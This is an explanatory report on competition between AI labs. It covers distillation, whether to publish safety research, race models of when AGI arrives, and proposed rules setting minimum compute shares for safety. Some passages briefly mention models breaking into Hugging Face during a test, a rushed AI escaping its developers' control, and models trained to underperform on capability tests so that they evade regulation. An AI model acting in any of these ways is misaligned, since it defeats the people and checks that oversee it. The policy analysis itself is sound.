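**There is little sign that losing results to rivals discourages AI labs from spending on research.** Economists of innovation commonly argue that it should, because a lab has less reason to pay for results it can't keep to itself. But Anthropic's estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while rivals were allegedly distilling its models on a large scale. A lead of a few months is apparently still enough to justify the spending. Anthropic might have spent even more without the distillation, but such fast growth makes the effect hard to see.

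If leaks did discourage capability research, they would delay AGI, which people who want more time for safety would welcome. The effect on safety research is more worrying, because a lab might leave an expensive safety problem to its rivals in the hope of using their solution for free.

But a lab often needs a safety method for its own products and will pay for it even if rivals can copy it. The lab also gains when rivals use the method, since a serious accident anywhere could harm the lab or bring strict rules for everyone. The argument about incentives is therefore weaker for safety than for capability, at least where the lab's own releases depend on the work.

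### Should safety researchers publish?

Rival labs can't adopt a safety method they don't know about, but publishing it doesn't ensure that they will. OpenAI published its work on human feedback, and other labs adopted the method widely, partly because it made their products better. Labs have less reason to copy a safety method that costs money or makes a model less useful. For instance, a rival could read about Anthropic's screening of its agents and decide not to devote compute to it.

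Bostrom treated safety separately for this reason. In his 2017 paper, he considers openness about safety methods, among other forms of openness, plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations.

The main objection is that publishing safety research also helps capability research. A participant in a forum discussion replied with an argument from the sizes of the two fields:

1. More than ten times as many people work on capability as on safety.
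2. Suppose the two groups are equally good at research. Even if every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability progress would speed up by less than 10 percent.
3. Safety researchers who aren't trying to advance capability should speed it up by less than that.
4. If they stopped publishing and this halved their pace, safety research would slow down by 50 percent.
5. Withholding would therefore sacrifice half of safety progress to avoid a gain in capability of less than 10 percent.

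Suppose AGI arrives in 60 months if safety researchers publish and in 66 months if they don't. If withholding halves the pace of their research, they get the equivalent of 33 months of work done before AGI instead of 60. Withholding leads to more safety research before AGI only if it slows that research by less than about 9 percent. If publishing speeds up capability progress by 1 percent, as in Christiano's upper estimate, that threshold falls to about 1 percent.

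The argument depends on two guesses. The first is how much secrecy would slow safety research, which nobody has measured, and the 50 percent is only an example. The second is that safety researchers contribute less to capability by accident than they would on purpose. Human feedback might be a counterexample, although the participant doubted that it had brought AGI much closer. The example also counts only the amount of research. If some safety work has to happen in sequence, as Soares argues, extra months could be worth more than the same amount of work done in parallel.

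In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most of its new research private by default. Its leaders worried that their way of thinking would spread from other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capability research there. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a post that criticises such caution, quotes someone involved who later thought the institute had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more. This person doesn't think the leaders had enough evidence for their worry.

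The post argues that secrecy harms safety in several ways. Researchers who can't talk freely do worse work. They may also avoid promising topics, because work that explains how to align a general intelligence is likely to explain something about how to build one. And the results never reach the people who build the strongest models, who need them most.

One reply agreed that these drawbacks are real but objected to a general rule. Some ideas, if true, would matter a lot for capability, and somebody would have to discover them on the way to AGI anyway. A safety researcher with such an idea can keep it private until someone else publishes it, then discuss it openly. Until then, safety work based on the idea also has to wait or continue with fewer people.

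Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan reach a similar conclusion in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). They find no general answer to whether interpretability work should be published, and suggest judging each result by how much it helps alignment compared with capability. Researchers would widely publish work that is of little use for capability, and would at first share riskier work only with a few trusted people and organisations.

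This approach avoids much of the trade-off in the forum argument, which compares publishing everything with publishing nothing. If a few results cause most of the capability gains, researchers could withhold those and keep most of the benefit of openness. But those results are hard to recognise early. Anthropic's researchers described induction heads to explain how language models work, and probably couldn't have predicted that another group would use them to design H3.

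Labs that withhold safety results may also have commercial motives. An outsider can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping a result private because it is dangerous or because it is valuable. Requiring labs to publish safety work would stop them from using danger as an excuse for commercial secrecy, but it would also release results that researchers had good reasons to hold back.

### Could slowing down lengthen a lead?

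A lab that slows down usually loses some of its lead, but better security could reverse this. The AI Futures Project argues that American labs are far from able to protect their models against a determined state. If they race to build AI that surpasses people, China might steal it almost as soon as it exists, leaving their lead at that level close to zero. The group thinks that progressing more slowly while security improves rapidly could produce a larger lead at the most important stage.

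Suppose a lab working at full speed will reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12, but won't have good security until month 18. A rival that can steal any model before then gets the dangerous model in month 12 or soon after. If the lab slows down and reaches the same level in month 18, the rival has to build its own model. If that takes the rival until month 24, the lab has gained a six-month lead by delaying its own progress six months.

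This works only if the rival is slow enough. If the rival could reach the dangerous level on its own in month 16, the slower lab would be two months behind instead of six months ahead. The security also has to be in place on time and prevent distillation as well as theft. If a lab protects its weights perfectly but sells access to the model, rivals can still train their own models on its answers.

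Slower progress also helps while security is poor, because rivals can steal or distil only weaker models. The AI Futures Project sees this as a reason to spend more time at lower levels of capability, although it would otherwise prefer most of a delay to come late in the takeoff. This reason largely disappears if a lab already has good security.

Building security may itself slow a lab down. Engineers who protect the weights aren't improving the next model, and researchers work more slowly when they can see only part of the code or need permission to use a model. This matters less for a lab that is going to slow down anyway. Such a lab could move engineers from capability research to security during the slowdown, which would make its lead harder to copy.

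## If one lab slows down, does AGI arrive later?

When the leading lab slows down, the first AGI arrives later, unless a rival steps in and builds it first. The size of the shift depends on three numbers, all in months:

- *d* is how long the leader delays itself.
- *g* is the leader's lead, measured here as the gap between the dates on which the leader and its closest rival would have built AGI.
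- *r* is how far the rival's date moves in response. It is negative if the rival finishes sooner.

If the leader was going to build AGI in month *T*, it now does so in month *T* + *d*, and the rival does so in month *T* + *g* + *r*. The first AGI comes from whichever lab finishes earlier, so its date moves by the smaller of *d* and *g* + *r*. With a lead of six months, this gives:

| What happens | *d* | *r* | First AGI | Who builds it |
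|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's delay is shorter than its lead | 3 | 0 | 3 months later | Leader |
| The leader's delay is longer than its lead | 12 | 0 | 6 months later | Rival |
| The rival also slows down | 12 | 4 | 10 months later | Rival |
| The rival speeds up by more than the lead | 12 | −8 | 2 months sooner | Rival |

In the last case, the leader's restraint brings AGI sooner, because the rival was six months behind and gains eight. With several rivals, the one with the smallest *g* + *r* sets the limit. Today's lead is a rough guide to *g*, since a rival whose compute is growing faster will close part of the gap before anyone builds AGI.

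If a lab behind the leader slows down, the date of the first AGI doesn't change unless the leader reacts, for example by spending more time on testing because it faces less pressure.

When it is uncertain which lab will finish first, a delay at the follower can also make AGI arrive later on average. Suppose the leader is equally likely to finish in month 20 or month 32, and the follower will finish in month 30. The first AGI then arrives in month 25 on average. If the follower slips by six months, the average becomes month 26. If the leader slips by six months instead, it becomes month 28.

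### What moves the rival's date?

A lab that slows down may lose researchers who want to work on the strongest models, customers who want to use them, and investors who expect it to fall behind. Rivals can use that talent, revenue and investment to speed up.

A rival would need a lot of extra compute to gain many months, though. In Gan's baseline, with an 18-month takeoff, a rival with 25 percent more research compute throughout would finish about 1.2 months sooner. To finish six months sooner, it would need more than three times as much compute. So losing some customers to a rival probably wouldn't erase a six-month lead, but it could erase a one-month lead, and the first AGI would then arrive about six days sooner than if the leader had never slowed down.

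Even 25 percent may be too high if several rivals share the leader's lost customers. The leader also keeps its existing models when it moves compute to safety research, so customers have little reason to leave until a rival offers a better model.

A rival that has been copying the leader, however, slows down when the leader stops improving. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. If these estimates are right, *r* would be the difference, between four and eight months.

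The estimate is a judgment by forecasters who spent "the better part of a week" on their proposals and don't show a calculation for it. It also applies to a halt by every American lab. If only one stopped, Chinese labs could still copy the others, and *r* would probably be much closer to zero.

A leading American lab's closest rival is likely to be another American lab, perhaps only a month or two behind. A long delay by the leading lab might therefore postpone the first AGI by no more than a month or two, even if China is much further behind.

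Many lab employees seem to see their position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international way to pace AI development. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI did pause some training on its own that summer, but only for two weeks, and a lab with even a small lead could pause that long without losing it.

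### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which a team with a longer lead can choose more safety and still win. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

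A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability, Δ, divided by *e*. One can see why by looking at the second team's choice:

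1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If the second team does this and wins, its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so that is roughly its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.
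5. The leader stays ahead by choosing Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40 percent. In this model, the leader also chooses more safety when the follower falls further behind, which is one way a follower's slowdown can matter.

The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to predict when AI arrives. It also has a sharp cutoff, because the team with the highest score always wins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a smoother contest, in which a lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. Suppose performance grows with the square root of compute and two labs start out equal. If one moves half its performance compute to safety and the other doesn't react,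 the first lab's chance of winning falls from 50 to 41 percent.

In their model, the odds that a lab avoids a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ).

- *A* is how productive safety work is.
- *X* is the lab's safety compute.
- α is how strongly safety responds to that compute.
- *p* is performance, which grows with performance compute to the power β.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

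Suppose α and β are both 1/2 and a lab doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the stronger system creates safety problems faster than the extra safety compute solves them. More generally, cheaper compute makes identical labs less safe if θ is greater than α/β.

Helping a careful lab stay ahead may not improve safety. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious lab as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster, they find that giving such a lab cheaper compute improves safety if its rival thinks safety is very easy. If the two labs' views differ only somewhat, the cheaper compute often reduces safety, because the rival cuts safety to keep up. An extremely large subsidy does improve safety, since rivals can barely compete and the favoured lab can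 concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of input values but have not proved them in general.

There is some evidence that people behave like the lab that cuts corners when it falls behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither:

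- Participants weren't significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent.
- Their general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict what they chose.

Unsafe choices instead seemed to depend on falling behind, seeing the opponent take risks, and starting out unsafe. The researchers hadn't preregistered this pattern as a prediction, so it should be tested again. If it holds for labs, a leader that slows down might lead followers to take fewer risks as they catch up, but it might abandon its own caution once it starts to fall behind.

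### Would rivals slow down too?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most optimistic answer. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model shows that if one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In the rule for the first AGI, *r* would then be positive.

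A lab that slows down will lead its rivals to relax only if they believe its commitment. An announcement alone gives them little reason to, because the lab could still be training a stronger model in secret.

The same model suggests why rivals might not stop altogether. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. A firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

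In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, whether rivals slow down depends on what they are competing for. Each lab has a business worth *B* if there is no catastrophe, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win, which has two opposing effects on them:

- An extra month of speed may now raise a rival's chance of winning by more, because it has a more even contest with the labs that remain.
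- The rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, since it now expects a larger share of the prize.

If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up when it is smaller. This threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down in this model. It rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so a larger group of rivals may well speed up.

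Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth three times *B*, which is exactly on the threshold, so a small slowdown has no effect on the others. A large one makes them slow down somewhat. The delays below follow from Gan's formula, and arrival means AI that dominates top human experts:

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Its own delay | Rivals' research share | Delay of the first arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
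|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 0 | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| 10% | 10 months | 46% | 0.5 months | 68% |
| 5% | 15 months | 44% | 0.7 months | 65% |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 35% | 2.1 months | 57% |

The three labs start level, so if one slows down, the first AGI is delayed only by as much as its rivals are. One lab can give up nearly all its capability research and delay AGI by just two months.

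The probability of catastrophe still falls by 18 percentage points. Most of this drop comes from the slowed lab's own models becoming much less dangerous, because Gan assumes that each lab accounts for a third of the total hazard. If the danger comes mainly from whichever lab reaches AGI first, the real benefit would be much smaller.

These results also depend on Gan's assumptions. He chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that three racing labs would put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. Each lab picks one research share for the whole period, so a rival can't watch the slower lab for six months and then change its own share.

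### Does the number of labs matter?

If a lab slows down so much that it effectively leaves the race, most race models suggest that the others will hurry less because they have fewer serious competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

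Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm then spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Merging labs would have the opposite effect. But they also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, so a lab that left the race and let its rivals take over its chips and staff could speed them up, even with one fewer competitor.

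In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute when another joins. In his baseline, two labs take 27.7 months to get through the takeoff period, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. These times depend on Gan's assumption that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, labs may put a smaller share into research as their number grows.

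### Should labs know how far ahead their rivals are?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it has a close rival takes more risks. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if the teams know nothing and 67 percent if they know everyone's capability.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how quickly to improve their AI while safety methods improve at a fixed rate. If the best AI gets ahead of those methods, the firms share a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. Pacing their AI development is harder to sustain when the firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them.

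The difference probably comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so they can't respond to what they learn about each other later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, and a firm that can see its rival speed up can respond quickly, which makes cheating less tempting. Real labs seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they see each other's releases every few months, though they can't easily see the models that rivals use internally.

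Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing is the only stable outcome if the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low enough, and that pacing is the only one if they are high enough. In between, either can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this reasoning for two countries before criticising it. In the table, a higher number means a better outcome for the first country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

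| | The other country doesn't race | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| The first country doesn't race | 3 | 0 |
| The first country races | 4 | 2 |

If the other country holds back, racing gives 4 instead of 3. If the other country races, racing gives 2 instead of 0. So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

The case for racing also assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who does, and that somebody else is racing or will. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether being first would allow such dominance and whether others are certain to race. It also argues that racing endangers the winner, because a rushed AI could escape its developers' control and a country that expects a rival to dominate it forever has a reason to attack before that happens.

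Suppose these dangers lower the value of racing by 1.5 in both columns. If the other country holds back, racing is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 for holding back too. If the other country races, racing is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 for holding back. Each country now wants to do what the other does, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

On these numbers, a leader that slows down visibly could persuade its rival to do the same. The leader would still lose out if the rival raced anyway, so it might start with a delay shorter than its lead. The AI Futures Project recommends something similar for the United States, which could slow down for a while and speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

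Labs are only loosely comparable to countries. A country can require all its labs to slow down, but a lab has several competitors, and its restraint fails if even one of them keeps racing.

### Does safety research hand the lead to reckless labs?

Some people worry that safety research could make the leading lab more reckless if governments don't regulate AI. The argument is:

1. Labs with stronger AI improve it faster.
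2. Cautious labs improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that researchers develop.
5. So more safety research slows the cautious labs, and reckless labs take the lead and extend it.

**Stronger AI speeds up research, but this alone doesn't lengthen a lead.** Suppose two labs follow the same path two months apart. The leader improves faster at any given moment because it has better models, but the follower still reaches every level two months later. The lead grows only if being ahead also brings in more money, chips or good researchers. Copying the leader helps the follower keep up.

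**Caution slows a lab only as much as it costs.** A rough estimate of that cost comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post about safety laws then under discussion. These laws would mainly require large labs to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report what they find and protect whistleblowers. The estimate has four steps:

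1. METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that runs such tests, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI might pay $25 million to do the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs thought that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent in total.
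4. The next likely demands, which were outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1 percent.

On this estimate, if American labs could train a model ten times as large as China's best, safety laws would reduce that to about 9.8 times. The post equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the laws would shorten that lead by three to six days. If a single lab gave up 2 percent of its research compute throughout Gan's 18-month takeoff, the delay would be about three days.

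By comparison, the Astral Codex Ten post cites projections that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. It even expresses doubt that safety rules would slow America relative to China, since some of them encourage labs to protect their models from theft and could make it harder to smuggle chips.

The 1 to 2 percent figure is an informal guess that covers only modest demands, not a long pause or moving a tenth of a lab's compute to safety. Still, it suggests that ordinary caution is unlikely to decide which lab leads. In Gan's baseline, a lab would have to give up about 29 percent of its research compute to lose a two-month lead.

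Anthropic is also some evidence against the claim that caution leaves a lab behind. It has a reputation for caution, yet its spending on compute quadrupled in a year. Caution hasn't kept it from attracting money, although one lab can't disprove the claim, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without its safeguards.

**A reckless lab seems more dangerous than a cautious one with equally strong AI.** But a lab's reputation is an imperfect guide to how safe it is. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test a careful lab would run.

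**Labs adopt safeguards unevenly when the safeguards cost more than they bring in.** Human-feedback training brought in more than it cost, so it spread without any law requiring it, while costly screening of AI agents may not. But safety research can also make a safeguard cheaper, which would make reckless labs more likely to adopt it and delay cautious labs less. More safety research therefore widens the gap between labs only if it mainly uncovers expensive new precautions.

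The argument is most convincing when two labs are almost level and the safeguard takes a lot of compute. In Gan's baseline, a cautious lab with a one-month lead falls behind if it gives up more than about 16 percent of its research compute. If the reckless lab doesn't react, it then reaches the endpoint first, a month later than the cautious lab would have if it had kept its compute.

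## What changes if every lab has to move resources at once?

If every lab has to make the same cut, no rival can overtake the leader by not cutting, so the first AGI can be delayed by much more than the leader's lead. Suppose two labs are on course to finish the takeoff period in months 18 and 20, and the first cuts its research share from 50 to 5 percent. If the second doesn't react, it finishes first, in month 20, and the first AGI arrives only two months late. If a law makes both labs cut, they finish in about months 33 and 36 under Gan's formula, so the first AGI arrives 15 months late.

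The leader also stays ahead, because equal cuts leave the ratio between the two labs' research compute unchanged. Its lead grows slightly, from 2 to 2.6 months. A lab that wouldn't slow down alone might therefore accept a law that slows everyone.

### Which rivals stay outside the rule?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, but they would have less to copy, which is why the AI Futures Project expects them to need about a year to catch up after an American halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this could work, using a follower that starts six months behind the leader. Each month the follower makes some progress through its own research and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by copying. Copying provides about 81 percent of its progress at first but less as the gap shrinks, so the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

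Gan chose these values to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his model isn't independent evidence for them. The result also depends heavily on the follower's resources. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

The AI Futures Project concludes that an American rule could gain a year or so at most if China didn't slow down too, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A domestic rule might also leave out companies too small to count as frontier labs. If the largest labs held back for 15 months, one of these companies could catch up, so the regulator would have to extend the rule to companies as they approached the frontier.

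The effect also depends on the kind of rule. In Gan's example, minimum compute shares spread the delay over the takeoff period. A cap on monthly risk, or a requirement to use older models for AI research, slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at high capability. The latter two rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the chance that one of the two countries does.

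### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the American government require each frontier lab to use:

- at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, and
- at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes, or for donations of compute to safety nonprofits.

At most 5 percent would remain for capability research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The group offers these percentages as examples. The group would begin with a simpler, temporary pause during which labs could use their compute only to serve outside customers.

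A safety minimum alone might not slow capability research at all, because the lab could take the compute from serving customers. The customer minimum prevents that. The table shows the delay when the compute has to come from capability research. These delays were calculated for this report with Gan's formula, and neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project reports them.

| Requirement | Customers | Safety | Capability research | Delay |
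|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| A third of research compute for safety | 45% | 18% | 37% | 1.8 months |
| 25% for safety | 45% | 25% | 30% | 3.0 months |
| 70% for customers | 70% | 5% | 25% | 4.1 months |
| Both minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% | 15.1 months |

Together, the two minimums cause a delay about twice the sum of their separate delays. Once customers have 70 percent, capability research has 25 points left, and the safety minimum takes 20 of them.

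The second row approximates the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues want spent on safety and ethical use. That shift would more than triple safety's share but delay the lab by less than two months. The approximation is rough because budgets also pay for staff, and work on ethical use isn't necessarily safety research.

### Why would labs have to publish their safety research?

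A lab that devotes 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety could gain a lot by labeling capability work as safety work. A regulator would struggle to catch this, since the lab knows far more about the work than the regulator does.

Publishing the work done with safety compute is meant to remove a lab's incentive to use that compute for capability research. If a lab used it to find a better training method, the lab would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the method free. Auditing would also be easier, because auditors could check whether the lab had published the work without deciding what it was for.

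The AI Futures Project suggests introducing the requirement gradually:

1. The safety minimum starts at around 5 percent, low enough that it would do little harm if labs spent all of it on capability.
2. Labs publish the results of everything they run on this compute. They also publish the code, except where the regulator has approved an exception in advance, for example for code that would reveal a model's architecture.
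3. Safety researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress comes out.
4. The regulator adjusts the rules until they produce safety progress without too much capability progress, then raises the minimum to something like 25 percent.

The main drawback is that the safety research could become less useful. A lab that has to publish its experiments may not want to use its newest methods in them. Its safety team might then study older or simpler systems, and the results might not apply to the most dangerous models. Exceptions to the publishing requirement would help, but the lab could use each one to hide capability work.

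The group isn't sure how to strike this balance, and it considers another design a serious alternative. Under that design, labs would keep their safety results private. Auditors would check that the work was really safety research and estimate how much each lab could gain from any capability insights. The regulator would then take those gains into account when setting the minimum.

### How much does spillover shorten the delay?

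The AI Futures Project assumes in modeling its proposal that the 25 percent of compute used for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent would in capability research. Each chip used for safety therefore contributes a fifth as much to capability as a chip used for capability research.

Gan's formula again gives the effect on the completion date. Its term for the lab at full speed, which finishes in month 18, is 1.83.

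- **Without spillover,** the research share falls from 50 to 5 percent, a tenfold cut. The square root of 10 is 3.16, and 3.16 × 1.83 is 5.78. The lab finishes in month 12 × log₂(6.78), or 33.1, which is 15.1 months late.
- **With spillover,** the lab progresses as if it had a research share of 10 percent, a fivefold cut. The square root of 5 is 2.24, and 2.24 × 1.83 is 4.09. The lab finishes in month 12 × log₂(5.09), or 28.2, which is 10.2 months late.

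Spillover therefore removes about a third of the delay. If compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, the delay would be 19.0 months without spillover and 12.5 months with it. All four figures are calculated from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan allows 12 months of delay and finds that a research share of 7.7 percent uses up exactly that much. A 5 percent share would exceed the limit by about three months without spillover, but would stay almost two months under it with the spillover that the AI Futures Project assumes. That difference of about five months could decide whether a foreign rival overtakes.

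Publication might also increase the spillover, because every lab could use the capability insights in every other lab's safety work. Suppose three labs each produce spillover worth five points of research compute, and none of it overlaps. Each lab then progresses as if it had a research share of 20 percent, and the delay falls to 5.5 months. This is an extreme case, since much of the work would overlap. A publication rule gives labs less reason to disguise capability work, but it could still speed up capability progress by spreading their findings, including to labs the rule doesn't cover.

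### What would a regulator most need to know?

A regulator may have to set compute shares before it knows how well safety research works. Gan uses 13 versions of safety research to test how much this ignorance matters. In some, safety research is more or less productive than he otherwise assumes, or its results partly stop working on stronger models. In three, it also advances capability, with a safety chip contributing a fifth as much to capability as a research chip, the same ratio as in the AI Futures Project's proposal.

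The regulator chooses one set of shares for the whole takeoff period. Its regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if it had chosen knowing the truth. It picks the shares that minimize its worst possible regret, within the limit on lost customer service.

In the ten versions without spillover, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline limit. With spillover, it reaches 5.9 points when customers can use all the compute that capability research releases at the end. Finding out in advance whether there is spillover would remove those 5.9 points, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce them at all.

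If safety compute also advances capability, this spillover means that customers get better models sooner and lose less service than the regulator expected. The regulator could therefore have moved more compute to safety within the same limit on lost service.

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares is 97 percent instead of 58 percent. But the same shares are still the best available, so knowing the true productivity wouldn't help the regulator choose.

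The test assumes information is free and perfect, and it covers only constant shares. It still suggests a regulator should try to measure spillover early, perhaps while the safety minimum is only 5 percent. Publishing new safety methods would help, because outsiders could test whether the methods also make models more capable.

### Other ways to pace AI

Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term design, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each lab's work, and the government would cap that risk directly. In the group's example, three labs would each be allowed an average risk of about 1 percent a month. The group guesses that this could cut the overall risk from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It admits that 1 percent is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion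 flight hours.

If there is no spillover, minimum shares for safety research fix the dates on which capabilities arrive, but the risk depends on how well that research works. A risk cap limits the risk but leaves the dates uncertain, and the most important unknown becomes how productive safety research is. Gan considers a cap that would cause a delay of a year at the productivity he assumes, but 25 months if safety research were half as productive and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

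The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) proposed a looser, conditional design in 2026. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to either of two uses:

- spreading existing AI more widely, by serving more users or building new applications, or
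- making further automation safer, through research on the models or through better defences in society, for example against cyberattacks.

IFP names no percentages, and no resources have to move until a lab crosses a threshold. It also says that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. AGI could then arrive later than it would with unrestrained automation but sooner than today's trend suggests, so whether the policy counts as a slowdown depends on which of the two it is compared with.

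According to Gan's summary, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that slower capability progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the essay sets out three steps: placing outside evaluators in the labs, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Evaluators alone don't slow a lab, but enforcing the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would require people with similar access.

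The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed the same month, also relies on oversight. Gan reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee. The accord sets no share of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether it should come from customers or capability research. A company could therefore comply without moving any compute.

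### Could a regulator enforce the shares?

The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the labs, with roughly the access of a privileged employee, to check that compute reported as serving customers was really used for that. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough if the penalties were sufficiently harsh. It also wants governments to develop technical checks, such as software that can prove what a chip has been running.

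The largest loophole is in the customer minimum. A lab could sell access to a friendly company, which would use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The compute would count as serving customers even though it helped develop the lab's next model. The lab could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data.

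Even a small leak would matter because the customer minimum is so large. If labs secretly used a tenth of the customer compute for capability research, and it was as effective as their own research chips, that would add seven percentage points to the permitted five. Gan's formula would then give a delay of 8.9 months instead of 15.1.

Labs could also prepare for a pause by generating training data in advance. A limit on shares doesn't limit how many chips a lab buys, and Gan notes that a lab held to a fixed research share might invest in more compute to regain its speed. It would need ten times as many chips for 5 percent of them to equal its old 50 percent. If ordinary growth doubles its chips every six months, it would have that many in about 20 months.

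For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants the government to track capability, using something like Epoch's index, and adjust the shares if progress is too fast. Labs might respond by training models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

### Who gains power?

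A government that can decide how labs use their chips could abuse that authority. The AI Futures Project thinks risk caps are more vulnerable to this than compute shares, because officials could punish a lab they disliked by judging it dangerous, and the bias would be hard to prove. A fixed compute share applies equally to every lab. A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations, but investigators would have clearer evidence to look for. IFP's criteria for good policy also include avoiding a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

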